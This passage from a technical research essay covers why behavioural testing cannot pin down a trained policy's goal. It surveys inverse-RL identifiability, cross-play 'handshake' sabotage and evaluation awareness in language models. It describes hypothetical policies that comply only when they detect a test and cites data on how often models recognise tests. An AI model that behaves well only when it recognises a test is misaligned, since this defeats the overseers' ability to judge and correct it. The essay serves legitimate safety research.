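The behavioral selection model starts from the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever parts of a network caused well-rewarded actions. For example, a coding agent might be rewarded for passing tests and for getting good grades from a second model that reviews its work. The agent could be motivated to get high reward, or it could have a long-term aim that it can advance only if its developers deploy it, which gives it a reason to score well now. It could also have several narrower aims, such as passing tests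 in one setting and getting good grades in another. A competent agent with any of these motivations could take the same highly rewarded actions, so selecting on behavior cannot distinguish between them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that the same training behavior could lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

Mallen and Shlegeris's argument is close to the proposition about identical trajectories, applied to systems too large for the experiments above. They also use "motivation" in a behavioral sense, without assuming that the network contains a corresponding structure. The argument is not an experimental result, and it doesn't establish how likely each motivation is.

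Mallen and Shlegeris turn to what they call implicit priors, which include simplicity, speed, and what the model learned from text before reinforcement learning. There are very many possible long-term aims, which might make a model more likely to end up with one of them. A commenter objected that counting goals is meaningless without knowing how readily networks learn each one. Agent-439 is weak evidence for this objection, because its goal is easy to think of but almost never occurred. Mallen and Shlegeris also concede that their model would be of little use if early training strongly shapes everything later.

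Learning from text could reduce the variety considerably. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, runs that start from the same model may tend to produce similar characters with similar goals. However, the 100 copies of BERT also started from the same model, and they still gave different answers about whether the lawyer had visited the doctor.

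## How many environments are enough to pin down a goal?

The same task can produce policies with different goals, so someone who receives a finished policy needs to find out which goal it has. Running the policy in more environments helps, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who look for reward functions that would explain observed behavior, have worked out how much. A goal is identifiable if no other goal would produce the same observations.

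### Many rewards fit one policy

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave an exact test of whether a policy is optimal for a given reward. Amin and Singh (2016) restate it in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let R list the reward for each state, let Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action a, and let P_π hold the same probabilities under the policy π. Then π is optimal exactly when, for every action a and in every state,

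(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state to an agent that follows π. So the next state under π must be worth at least as much, on average, as the next state under any other action.

Suppose a corridor has three squares, γ is 0.9, and a policy always steps right until it reaches the last square, where it stays. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 for the left, middle and right squares pass the test. So do 0, 1 and 1, and even 0.8, 0 and 1, where the agent leaves a square worth 0.8 to reach one worth 1.

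No experiment can rule out a constant reward, such as 5, 5 and 5, because every policy is optimal under it. Amin and Singh therefore require an algorithm to find the right reward only when the agent's reward is not constant.

### Differences that never affect behavior

Some rewards differ on paper but lead to the same behavior everywhere. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number only changes the units. Another harmless change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it with a function Φ that assigns a number to each state:

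R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′. Over a whole trajectory, the amount the agent gains on entering a state cancels the amount it loses on leaving. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the agent cannot change its starting state s₀.

In the coin corridor, where there is no discounting, let Φ be the negative of the distance to the coin. The agent then earns an extra 1 for each step toward the coin and loses 1 for each step away, so every route to the coin earns the same extra total.

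Adding a constant to every reward is the special case where Φ is the same in every state. This doesn't change which policies are optimal in a task that never ends, but if the episode stops at the coin, an extra point per step would give the agent a reason to avoid it.

Rewards that differ only by scaling or potential shaping make the same behavior optimal in every environment with the same discount factor. They therefore count as one goal if goals are defined by behavior, and an analyst doesn't need to tell them apart. Someone who thinks of a goal as an internal representation may still care which of these rewards the network contains, but would have to examine the network's internals to find out.

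### When the experimenter can build any environment

Other ambiguities disappear with more experiments. Amin and Singh prove this for an experimenter who can choose how each action moves the agent among d states and who sees what the agent would do in every state. Their algorithm needs only two actions.

1. Put the states in pairs. In each pair, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner state. The agent's choice shows which state it values at least as much as the other.
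2. Keep the preferred state from each pair, form new pairs, and repeat until one state is left. This is the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
3. For each remaining state s, let one action stay in s forever. The other action is a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α, and otherwise permanently to the best.
4. If the agent gambles, make the gamble worse. If it stays, make the gamble better. Halve the range of possible values of α each time, for all states at once.

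Suppose the worst state has reward 0 and the best state has reward 1. If an agent is indifferent between staying in state s and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and the best state otherwise, the reward of s is 1 − α. For example, if the coin is worth 1 and an empty square is worth 0, an agent that would rather stay at the end wall than take an even gamble between the coin and the empty square values the wall at 0.5 or more. Seven such choices, with the odds adjusted each time to halve the remaining range, fix the wall's value to within 0.01.

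The algorithm finds every reward to within ε, apart from scale and an added constant, and the number of experiments it needs grows as log(d/ε). With d = 1,000 states and ε = 0.01, it needs about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 for the gambles, or 27 in all.

This number is small partly because it counts environments instead of choices. With twenty binary features, there are more than a million possible states. The algorithm would need only about 47 environments, but the experimenter would have to know the agent's choice in every state of each one. The environments would also be strange, since a single step might have to carry the agent from one end of a level to the other.

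### A fixed menu of environments

Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments. Each observed policy rules out some rewards, and the experimenter wants to shrink the volume of the region that remains. A greedy algorithm always picks the environment that is guaranteed to remove the most volume, whatever the agent does there. The algorithm chooses environments to learn about a policy, unlike regret-based level design, which chooses them to change one.

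Suppose the best strategy is guaranteed to remove a certain volume in n experiments. The greedy algorithm comes within ε of that volume after at most n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is an upper limit on the starting volume. If ε is a thousandth of V, this bound is about 7n experiments.

Amin and Singh tested a greedy algorithm for choosing mazes on simulated agents in 10-by-10 mazes where the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the others were worth nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward was above 5, even for the best of many attempts. After 25 mazes, the greedy algorithm had an error of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy algorithm needed 16 mazes to match that random method's error after 25.

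The guarantee is only relative to the menu of environments, though. If the coin is on the right in every environment on the menu, the menu still would not separate the coin goal from the right-end goal.

Sometimes the analyst cannot choose at all. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an assistant that acts for a person in a series of tasks set by someone else. The person shows it the right behavior whenever its plan falls more than ε short of the best. The assistant keeps track of a region that contains the person's reward, acts on the reward at its center, and cuts the region down after each mistake. If the reward consists of d unknown numbers between −1 and 1, it makes at most

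2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε)

mistakes. For ten numbers and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of mistakes must grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

This limits how many mistakes the assistant makes, but not when it makes them. If the tasks keep repeating, the assistant can do everything right without learning the rest of the reward.

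### How two environments can be enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two environments are sometimes enough. They assume that an agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the randomness of its choices, measured as entropy, and that the analyst knows λ. Building on earlier work, they write the reward as

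r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v(s) is the value of state s and T gives the probability of each next state. If the analyst sees only one agent, any choice of v produces a reward that fits. A second agent with the same reward, in an environment with different dynamics, gives a second equation for the same r. Together they determine the reward up to a constant exactly when

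rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2|S| − 1.

Here |S| is the number of states, and the matrix stacks the rows for every action. Its rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others.

For example, suppose there are two squares, left and right, and two actions, stay and switch, and both agents have γ = ½. Switching always works in the first environment but only half the time in the second. This gives the following matrix.

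| Action and current square | First environment, left | First environment, right | Second environment, left | Second environment, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, left | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Stay, right | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Switch, left | 1 | −½ | ¾ | −¼ |
| Switch, right | −½ | 1 | −¼ | ¾ |

The bottom row equals the sum of the top two rows minus the third. The top three rows are independent, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two agents reveal the reward. If switching always worked in both environments, the rank would be only 2.

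An agent that often switches from left to right may want to be on the right, or it may like the act of switching. If switching starts to fail half the time, an agent that wants to be on the right has less reason to try, while one that likes switching has as much reason as before.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and all met the condition. Reducing the share of random movement from 40 to 20 percent was enough in a grid of 100 squares.

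Agents that choose noisily reveal more about their goals than perfect ones, because how often they choose an action shows how much they prefer it. Skalse and colleagues find that choices with a known kind of noise narrow down the reward further than optimal choices do. However, the analyst needs accurate estimates of the choice probabilities, and estimating small ones can take many episodes.

### Features the agent cannot influence

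Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of agents can fully reveal the reward if some feature of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the environment, as the weather might. This holds even if the feature changes differently in each environment.

An agent might value sunshine for its own sake. This preference can change what the agent does only in environments where it can affect the weather.

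The coin's position in the corridor is also a feature of this kind, because the agent cannot move the coin there. We can still tell A from B, since their goals concern where the agent is as well as where the coin is. But we could not detect a preference for having the coin on the left, wherever the agent is. An agent with that preference would look just like A until it reached a level where it could push the coin.

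An analyst who only wants to predict behavior may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues call two environments sufficient for a third if every reward that explains the agents' behavior in the first two gives an optimal policy in the third. They tested this in a grid where wind pushed the agent around. No number of agents was enough to identify the reward, but four agents in different wind conditions were enough to train an optimal policy for new ones.

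### Which ambiguities matter in a new environment

Skalse and colleagues show that some ambiguities in the reward don't matter until the dynamics change. Suppose an action leads to square X or square Y with equal probability. The action has an average value of 1 whether the reward is 1 for either square or 101 for X and −99 for Y. If the action always leads to Y in a new environment, it is worth 1 under the first reward and −99 under the second.

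When the dynamics change in this way for many states and actions, a reward that fits the old environment perfectly can have almost any values in the new one. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads, so the result doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

| Change to the reward | Visible in one environment? | Can it change the best behavior elsewhere? |
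|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Only if the choices have known noise | No |
| Potential shaping | No | No, with the same discount factor |
| Shift reward between an action's possible results, keeping the average | No | Yes, if their probabilities change |
| Change the reward in states the agent cannot reach | Not from trajectories | Yes, if the agent can reach them there |

The bottom row describes the corridor at *a* = 0, because the coin goal and the right-end goal assign different rewards only in states where the coin is on the left.

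### Where trained networks may differ from the theory

These theorems describe ideal agents, and trained networks may break several of their assumptions.

- The agent chooses optimally or with a known kind of noise. A network may instead make the same mistake every time, and the analyst could take this for a preference.
- The agent has the same reward in every environment. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied seems to break this assumption, while Brown and Young's agents mostly fit it.
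- The agent sees the whole state, and the analyst knows what it would do there. A network may see only part of a level, and the analyst may see only a few trajectories.
- The agent is equally competent everywhere. Suppose it chooses the coin over the wall 99 percent of the time in familiar levels but only 60 percent in unfamiliar ones, because it gets confused. An analyst who assumes the same noise in both would conclude that its preference for the coin is about 11 times weaker in the unfamiliar levels.

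Competence also includes noticing that the rules have changed. In the two-square example, a trained network may have no way to see that switching now fails half the time. It would then make the same choices in both environments. For identical choices, the equations of Rolland and colleagues have only one solution, apart from a constant:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s).

The analyst would conclude that the agent values each action for its own sake, in exact proportion to how readily the agent takes it. The calculation would be correct, but the conclusion would be wrong if the agent wanted to reach the right-hand square and did not know that the rules had changed.

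### When the agent's rationality is unknown

It might seem that the analyst could infer the agent's mistakes along with its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why behavior alone cannot settle both. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy:

p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward, some planner connects them. Policy A, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

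- It wants the coin and plans well.
- It wants to avoid the coin and always chooses the worst plan.
- It wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.
- It wants, at each step, to do exactly what it does.

More environments need not help, because A's behavior in all of them can fit both the description that it wants the coin and plans well and the description that it wants to avoid the coin and plans badly. Preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds almost nothing to this length, so the two descriptions are about equally simple. The score of MacDermott and colleagues has the same limitation.

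The descriptions with a fixed rule or with a separate reward for each action are also among the simplest. A short program can compute the policy from any planner and reward that fit, then turn that policy into either description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that a description most people would find reasonable is more complex because it has to specify all of a person's biases.

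Armstrong and Mindermann respond by adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be inferred from observation. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also point to a promising method that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit an agent's systematic errors.

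Two other replies apply specifically to trained policies. The first is that we know training rewarded the policy for reaching the coin, so it would be odd if it wanted to avoid the coin and failed every time. This still assumes something about what training produces, but the assumption is more reasonable than one we could make about an agent of unknown origin.

The other reply is that the problem matters less if we only want to predict what a policy does. All four descriptions of A predict that it will go to the coin and distinguish it from B. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with machines that infer what people want and act on it, for which confusing a reward with its opposite would be disastrous.

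But this second reply works only when the analyst already knows the whole policy. An analyst who has seen A in ten levels wants to predict what it will do in the eleventh. The hypothesis that A wants the coin and plans well gives a prediction, but the hypothesis that A follows a fixed rule gives one only if the analyst knows the rule for that level. The analyst therefore needs some assumption about competence to predict behavior in untested levels from behavior in tested ones.

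### Why an arbitrary network has no such number

Suppose an analyst tests a policy in n levels and it goes to the coin in all of them. Another policy could do the same in those levels and go to the right end everywhere else. This second policy could even be optimal for a single reward function, one that rewards the coin in the tested levels and the right end in the others. So for an arbitrary network, the analyst can pin down the goal only by testing every level that matters.

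The theory gives small numbers because it restricts which goals are possible. Rolland and colleagues show how much this can help in a 400-state model of a company's investments. The model includes a productivity level that the company cannot influence, so no number of agents could reveal an unrestricted reward. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, two agents were enough to reveal it exactly.

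A few well-chosen levels may be enough to identify a network's goal, but only if the network remains competent and has a stable goal that a short list of features can describe. Brown and Young's results suggest that simple agents can come close to meeting these conditions. But their agents chose between objects that differed only in color and shape, and a goal that depends on combinations of many features could require far more levels.

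An analyst can still estimate how often a policy misbehaves without assuming anything about goals. If the policy doesn't fail on any of 300 levels drawn at random from those it will meet in use, its failure rate is below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This result doesn't identify the goal, and it reveals little about situations too rare to appear in the sample. It also assumes that the policy behaves the same way in the test as in use, which may not be true if it can tell the two apart.

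## What if a policy can tell that it is being tested?

Suppose every corridor level the designers build for training or testing has a white border, and levels in real use don't. A new policy, H, goes to the coin when it sees the border and to the right end when it doesn't. H passes every test with the coin on the left, so an analyst who relies on those tests will mistake it for A. Held-out levels and counterfactual probes reveal a goal only if the policy acts on that goal during the test.

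This can go wrong even when no policy has a goal to hide. The clearest examples come from games in which two players cooperate.

### Spoiling the game for strangers

Many diversity measures treat two routes to the same result as different strategies. In cooperative games, researchers have tried to avoid this by training policies in teams and then swapping partners between teams. If the mixed teams score as well as the original teams, the differences between the original teams probably don't matter for the task, but if the mixed teams score badly, the original teams seem to have incompatible strategies. A search can therefore look for teams that score well with their own members (self-play) and badly with members of other teams (cross-play).

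Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, explain how policies can exploit a diversity measure that rewards low scores in cross-play, where players from different teams are paired. Their example is Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve food. One player starts by putting a plate in an odd place. A partner from the same team picks it up, but a partner from another team ignores it, and the first player then stops cooperating. This opening move, called a handshake, barely lowers a team's score in self-play but makes its cross-play score very low, so training reinforces it. Two teams that cook in the same way can then count as completely different.

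Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, measured this behavior in a card game where players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints. They counted how often a player played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. A well-trained policy playing with itself did this about 0.06 times per game. Policies trained only to do well in self-play and badly in cross-play did it 1.1 to 2.4 times per game with the partners they were trained to differ from, and 1.6 times with partners not used in their training. These policies did use different hints from their partners, so their low scores partly reflected real differences, but the scores alone were not enough to tell how much.

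Training had rewarded these policies for scoring low with strangers, and recognizing a stranger was an easy way to do that. Pagliardini and colleagues warned about a similar shortcut in held-out data.

### Two repairs and a game that may defeat them

Sarkar and colleagues try to prevent handshakes with what they call mixed-play. In the first part of an episode, the moves come at random from self-play or cross-play. At a random moment, the players switch to self-play without notice and earn the normal reward for the rest of the game. A policy that spoils the game whenever the opening looks strange will now often lose reward. Each new policy π minimizes

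−J(π, π) + α J(π, π\*) − β J_M(π, π\*),

where J is the expected return of a team, π\* is the most compatible policy found so far, J_M is the return in mixed-play, and α and β are weights.

A test of this used a small game where two players move along a line and try to land on the same spot. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty.

| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Self-play score (best possible is 2) | Cross-play games where a player stepped off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
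|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 16 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0 percent | 24 percent |

A moderate weight on mixed-play worked best; with too much, the new policy often just copied the old one. Mixed-play also helped in Overcooked with 25 human partners. In one kitchen, an agent that had learned from policies trained with mixed-play averaged 3.68, compared with 2.48 for an agent that had learned from policies trained without it.

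At every turn, Cui and colleagues choose a new imaginary partner for the policy being trained. With some probability, this partner is the policy that the new policy should differ from, and the method then reverses the reward. It also redraws the hidden cards as if this partner had made all the earlier moves, so the game so far doesn't reveal whether a high or a low score will earn reward. Spoiling fell to between 0.05 and 0.10 cards per game. However, Sarkar and colleagues point out that the method can't work in a game where the players see everything, because there is nothing hidden to redraw.

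Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* that both repairs miss part of the problem. In one example, one player picks a row of a table, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The two best teams are top with left and bottom with right. Each scores 1 in self-play, and both mixed teams score 0 in cross-play. Suppose the first team's column player switches from left to middle. Its self-play score drops to 0.9, and one of the mixed teams drops from 0 to −1. If the search adds the self-play scores and subtracts λ times the cross-play scores, the total changes from 2 to 1.9 + λ. The search therefore chooses middle over left whenever λ is above 0.1, even though left earns more than middle whichever row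 the partner picks.

The players choose once and see nothing beforehand, so neither can tell whether its partner is a stranger. Hiding the partner's identity can't prevent this kind of sabotage, because the measure itself rewards it.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require each policy to be the best response to at least one partner. Middle is not the best response to any partner, so this rule excludes it. In practice, they train each policy only to score well with a helper, and the helper steers it toward diversity. They compare methods in a small Overcooked kitchen.

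| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-play minimization | 240 | 1.25 |
| Mixed-play | 220 | 2 |
| Rational policy gradient | 240 | 240 |

With the first two methods, agents blocked their partners by standing in front of the plate dispenser. The last result suggests that this kitchen allows very little real diversity, and that the near-zero scores were therefore misleading.

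The evidence against mixed-play is fairly strong. The case against Cui and colleagues' method is weaker, because the experiments seem to have used a plain form of cross-play minimization instead. Cui and colleagues also designed their method for games where players take turns, and they reduce the reward for incompatibility to zero in the last stages of training. A policy might then go back from middle to left. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has no formal guarantee either.

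### What a finite set of tests can establish

In cross-play, policies with similar strategies looked different. A policy like H creates the opposite problem, because it looks the same as A in every test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this problem by writing a policy as π(a | h, z), where h is the interaction so far and z is the value of some signal Z that the policy can observe. The policy is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on Z and Z carries information about the test E, meaning I(Z; E) > 0. In the corridor, the white border is such a signal. A policy can meet this definition without having any concept of a test.

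His theorem makes three assumptions.

- The evaluator observes the policy in a finite set of interactions.
- The set of possible policies includes some whose actions depend on z.
- Two policies in this set agree in every tested interaction but differ elsewhere.

No test limited to those interactions can then tell the two policies apart. The proof is the same as the earlier one about identical training trajectories, except that it uses test records instead of trajectories and averages over z.

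The theorem's importance depends mostly on the third assumption, that the set of possible policies is rich enough to contain such a pair. One level with the coin on the left is enough to tell A from B if they are the only possible policies, but not if H is also possible. Santos-Grueiro considers a rich set realistic for large language models, since many policies can fit any finite set of observations. The results on identifying rewards assume a fixed goal across environments, which rules out a policy that changes its goal when it notices a test. The theorem doesn't establish that training will produce a policy like H, or how often, but Santos-Grueiro demonstrates with a small language model that a policy can comply under test conditions and behave differently elsewhere.

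Two policies could satisfy the third assumption without responding to any signal, because nobody tested a level where they behave differently. More tests would then help. A signal makes the problem harder, because H can behave differently in two levels that are identical except for the border, and adding even a million levels with borders would not reveal this.

Santos-Grueiro points out that tests can still find failures and measure how well a policy behaves under the tested conditions. If a policy ignores the coin during a test, the analyst has learned something about it, but a pass is harder to interpret.

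He also derives a limit on how much a signal can change behavior. Let R record whether the policy is in a test or in real use, with equal probability. Then

V ≤ √(2 I(Z; R)),

where V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. If I(Z; R) is 0.01 in natural units, the probability of going to the coin can differ by up to 14 percentage points. Reducing the limit to 1 point would require cutting the information to 0.00005, so even a faint signal leaves room for a noticeable change.

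### Overfitting to a test or hiding from it

Another policy, F, has learned to find the coin by its distance from the white border. F passes the same tests as H but gets lost when the border is missing, because it has overfitted to a feature of the designers' levels. H competently pursues a different goal when the border is missing. Santos-Grueiro calls F's dependence on the border incidental and H's strategic. His theorem covers both because they look the same during the test.

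He gives a simulated example in which an agent crosses lava by a bridge. In tests, the bridge always has guardrails. One policy avoids the lava everywhere, and another takes a shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test episodes, the two policies failed 0.009 and 0.008 percent of the time, respectively. When only half the levels had guardrails, the failure rates were 0.024 and 48.4 percent. The second policy needed only a simple rule about guardrails to pass the tests, not an understanding of what a test is.

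An analyst can try to separate F from H by removing the border. F should become incompetent, while H should go steadily to the right end. But if H can recognize tests in other ways, it may still go to the coin. The analyst could then vary several signs of testing. F should respond only to the border, while a policy that hides its goal should respond to anything that suggests a test.

Training F on levels without borders should make it more reliable, but training H against the failures that testers find might instead make it better at recognizing tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert misbehavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing the tests.

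### How often language models recognize tests

Researchers have measured recognition by asking models, by reading what they write unprompted, and by examining their activations. These methods give very different figures.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability. Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's closed models, the newest scored highest, so later models may do better.

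At a score of 0.89, some cutoff must flag tests at a rate at least 53 percentage points higher than the rate for real use. A policy that acted on such a cutoff could behave very differently in the two settings. But Li and colleagues measured only whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Which model had written a transcript explained about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, and every model rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models.

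Asking a policy whether it is being tested can give the opposite trend from checking whether it says so unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute that Anthropic published in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
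| Identified the test when asked afterward | 12.5 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0 percent | 2.3 percent |

The models' spontaneous remarks alone would suggest that the newer model recognized fewer tests. But the question could have prompted some of the recognition, so the upper row doesn't show what the models had noticed during the task.

*The Evaluation Differential* cites a figure of about 9 percent for how often Claude Opus 4.7 said it recognized that it was being tested in one alignment test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate in its own tests and treats it as a lower bound, because models may recognize a test without mentioning it. Such remarks can also be false alarms. Donnelly and colleagues used a second model to read the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, and found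 suspicions of being evaluated in 9.5 percent of real conversations but only 0.5 percent of cases in a test of harmful agent behavior. Some of the real users were probably trying to trick the model, which could make their conversations look like tests.

According to *The Evaluation Differential*, Anthropic has also looked inside a model for signs that it recognized it was being tested. It found them in about 26 percent of problems from a software benchmark and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Coding problems also differ from ordinary chats in subject and style, so the signs may partly reflect those differences.

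It is less clear how much recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which a model's stated recognition of a test had little effect on its behavior, and another in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it were separate abilities. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which changing a model's internal signs of test awareness did change safety-relevant behavior. One outside evaluator has already declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

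### Making tests harder to recognize

An evaluator can draw tests from real use, for example by taking a real conversation, removing the last response, and having the model under test write a new one. This mainly helps held-out environments, but it also makes it safer to estimate a policy's failure rate from a random sample of levels.

The rewritten conversations can still contain clues to the test. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, but the original model's influence remained about as strong as before. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. Real use may also lack the situations that reveal a goal. If the coin is on the left in one real level out of 1,000, a sample of 300 levels has a 26 percent chance of including one.

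Another response is to make tests indistinguishable from training. This suits counterfactual probes, which can start from an ordinary training level and change only one feature. It should help with policies that react to anything unfamiliar, much as mixed-play reduced handshakes. But a test that matches training completely, with the coin on the right, can't distinguish A from B. Moving the coin to the left makes the test informative, but if the coin is only ever on the left in tests, the policy may be able to tell that it is being tested.

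This reply also fails against H, because H goes to the coin in training levels as well. The same problem arises with Mallen and Shlegeris's example of an agent that scores well so that its developers will deploy it. A test has to look like real use to reveal the goal of such a policy.

Internal evidence offers a way around the problem and can make the other two remedies more useful. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. When they adjusted its activations during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. If this worked reliably, an analyst could run a held-out level or a probe while keeping the policy from recognizing it as a test.

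However, the analyst first has to detect that the policy recognizes the test. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods for detecting unspoken recognition. They used a model they had trained to provide a label for when it recognized a test. None of the methods worked reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues. The result comes from one 27-billion-parameter model, so detection might work better with other methods or models.

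Erasing a policy's coin signal in ordinary training levels could separate A from B but would not separate A from H. Both A and H use the coin's position there, so both might get lost without it. The analyst would have to find the signal for the border instead, and would need some reason to suspect that the border mattered.
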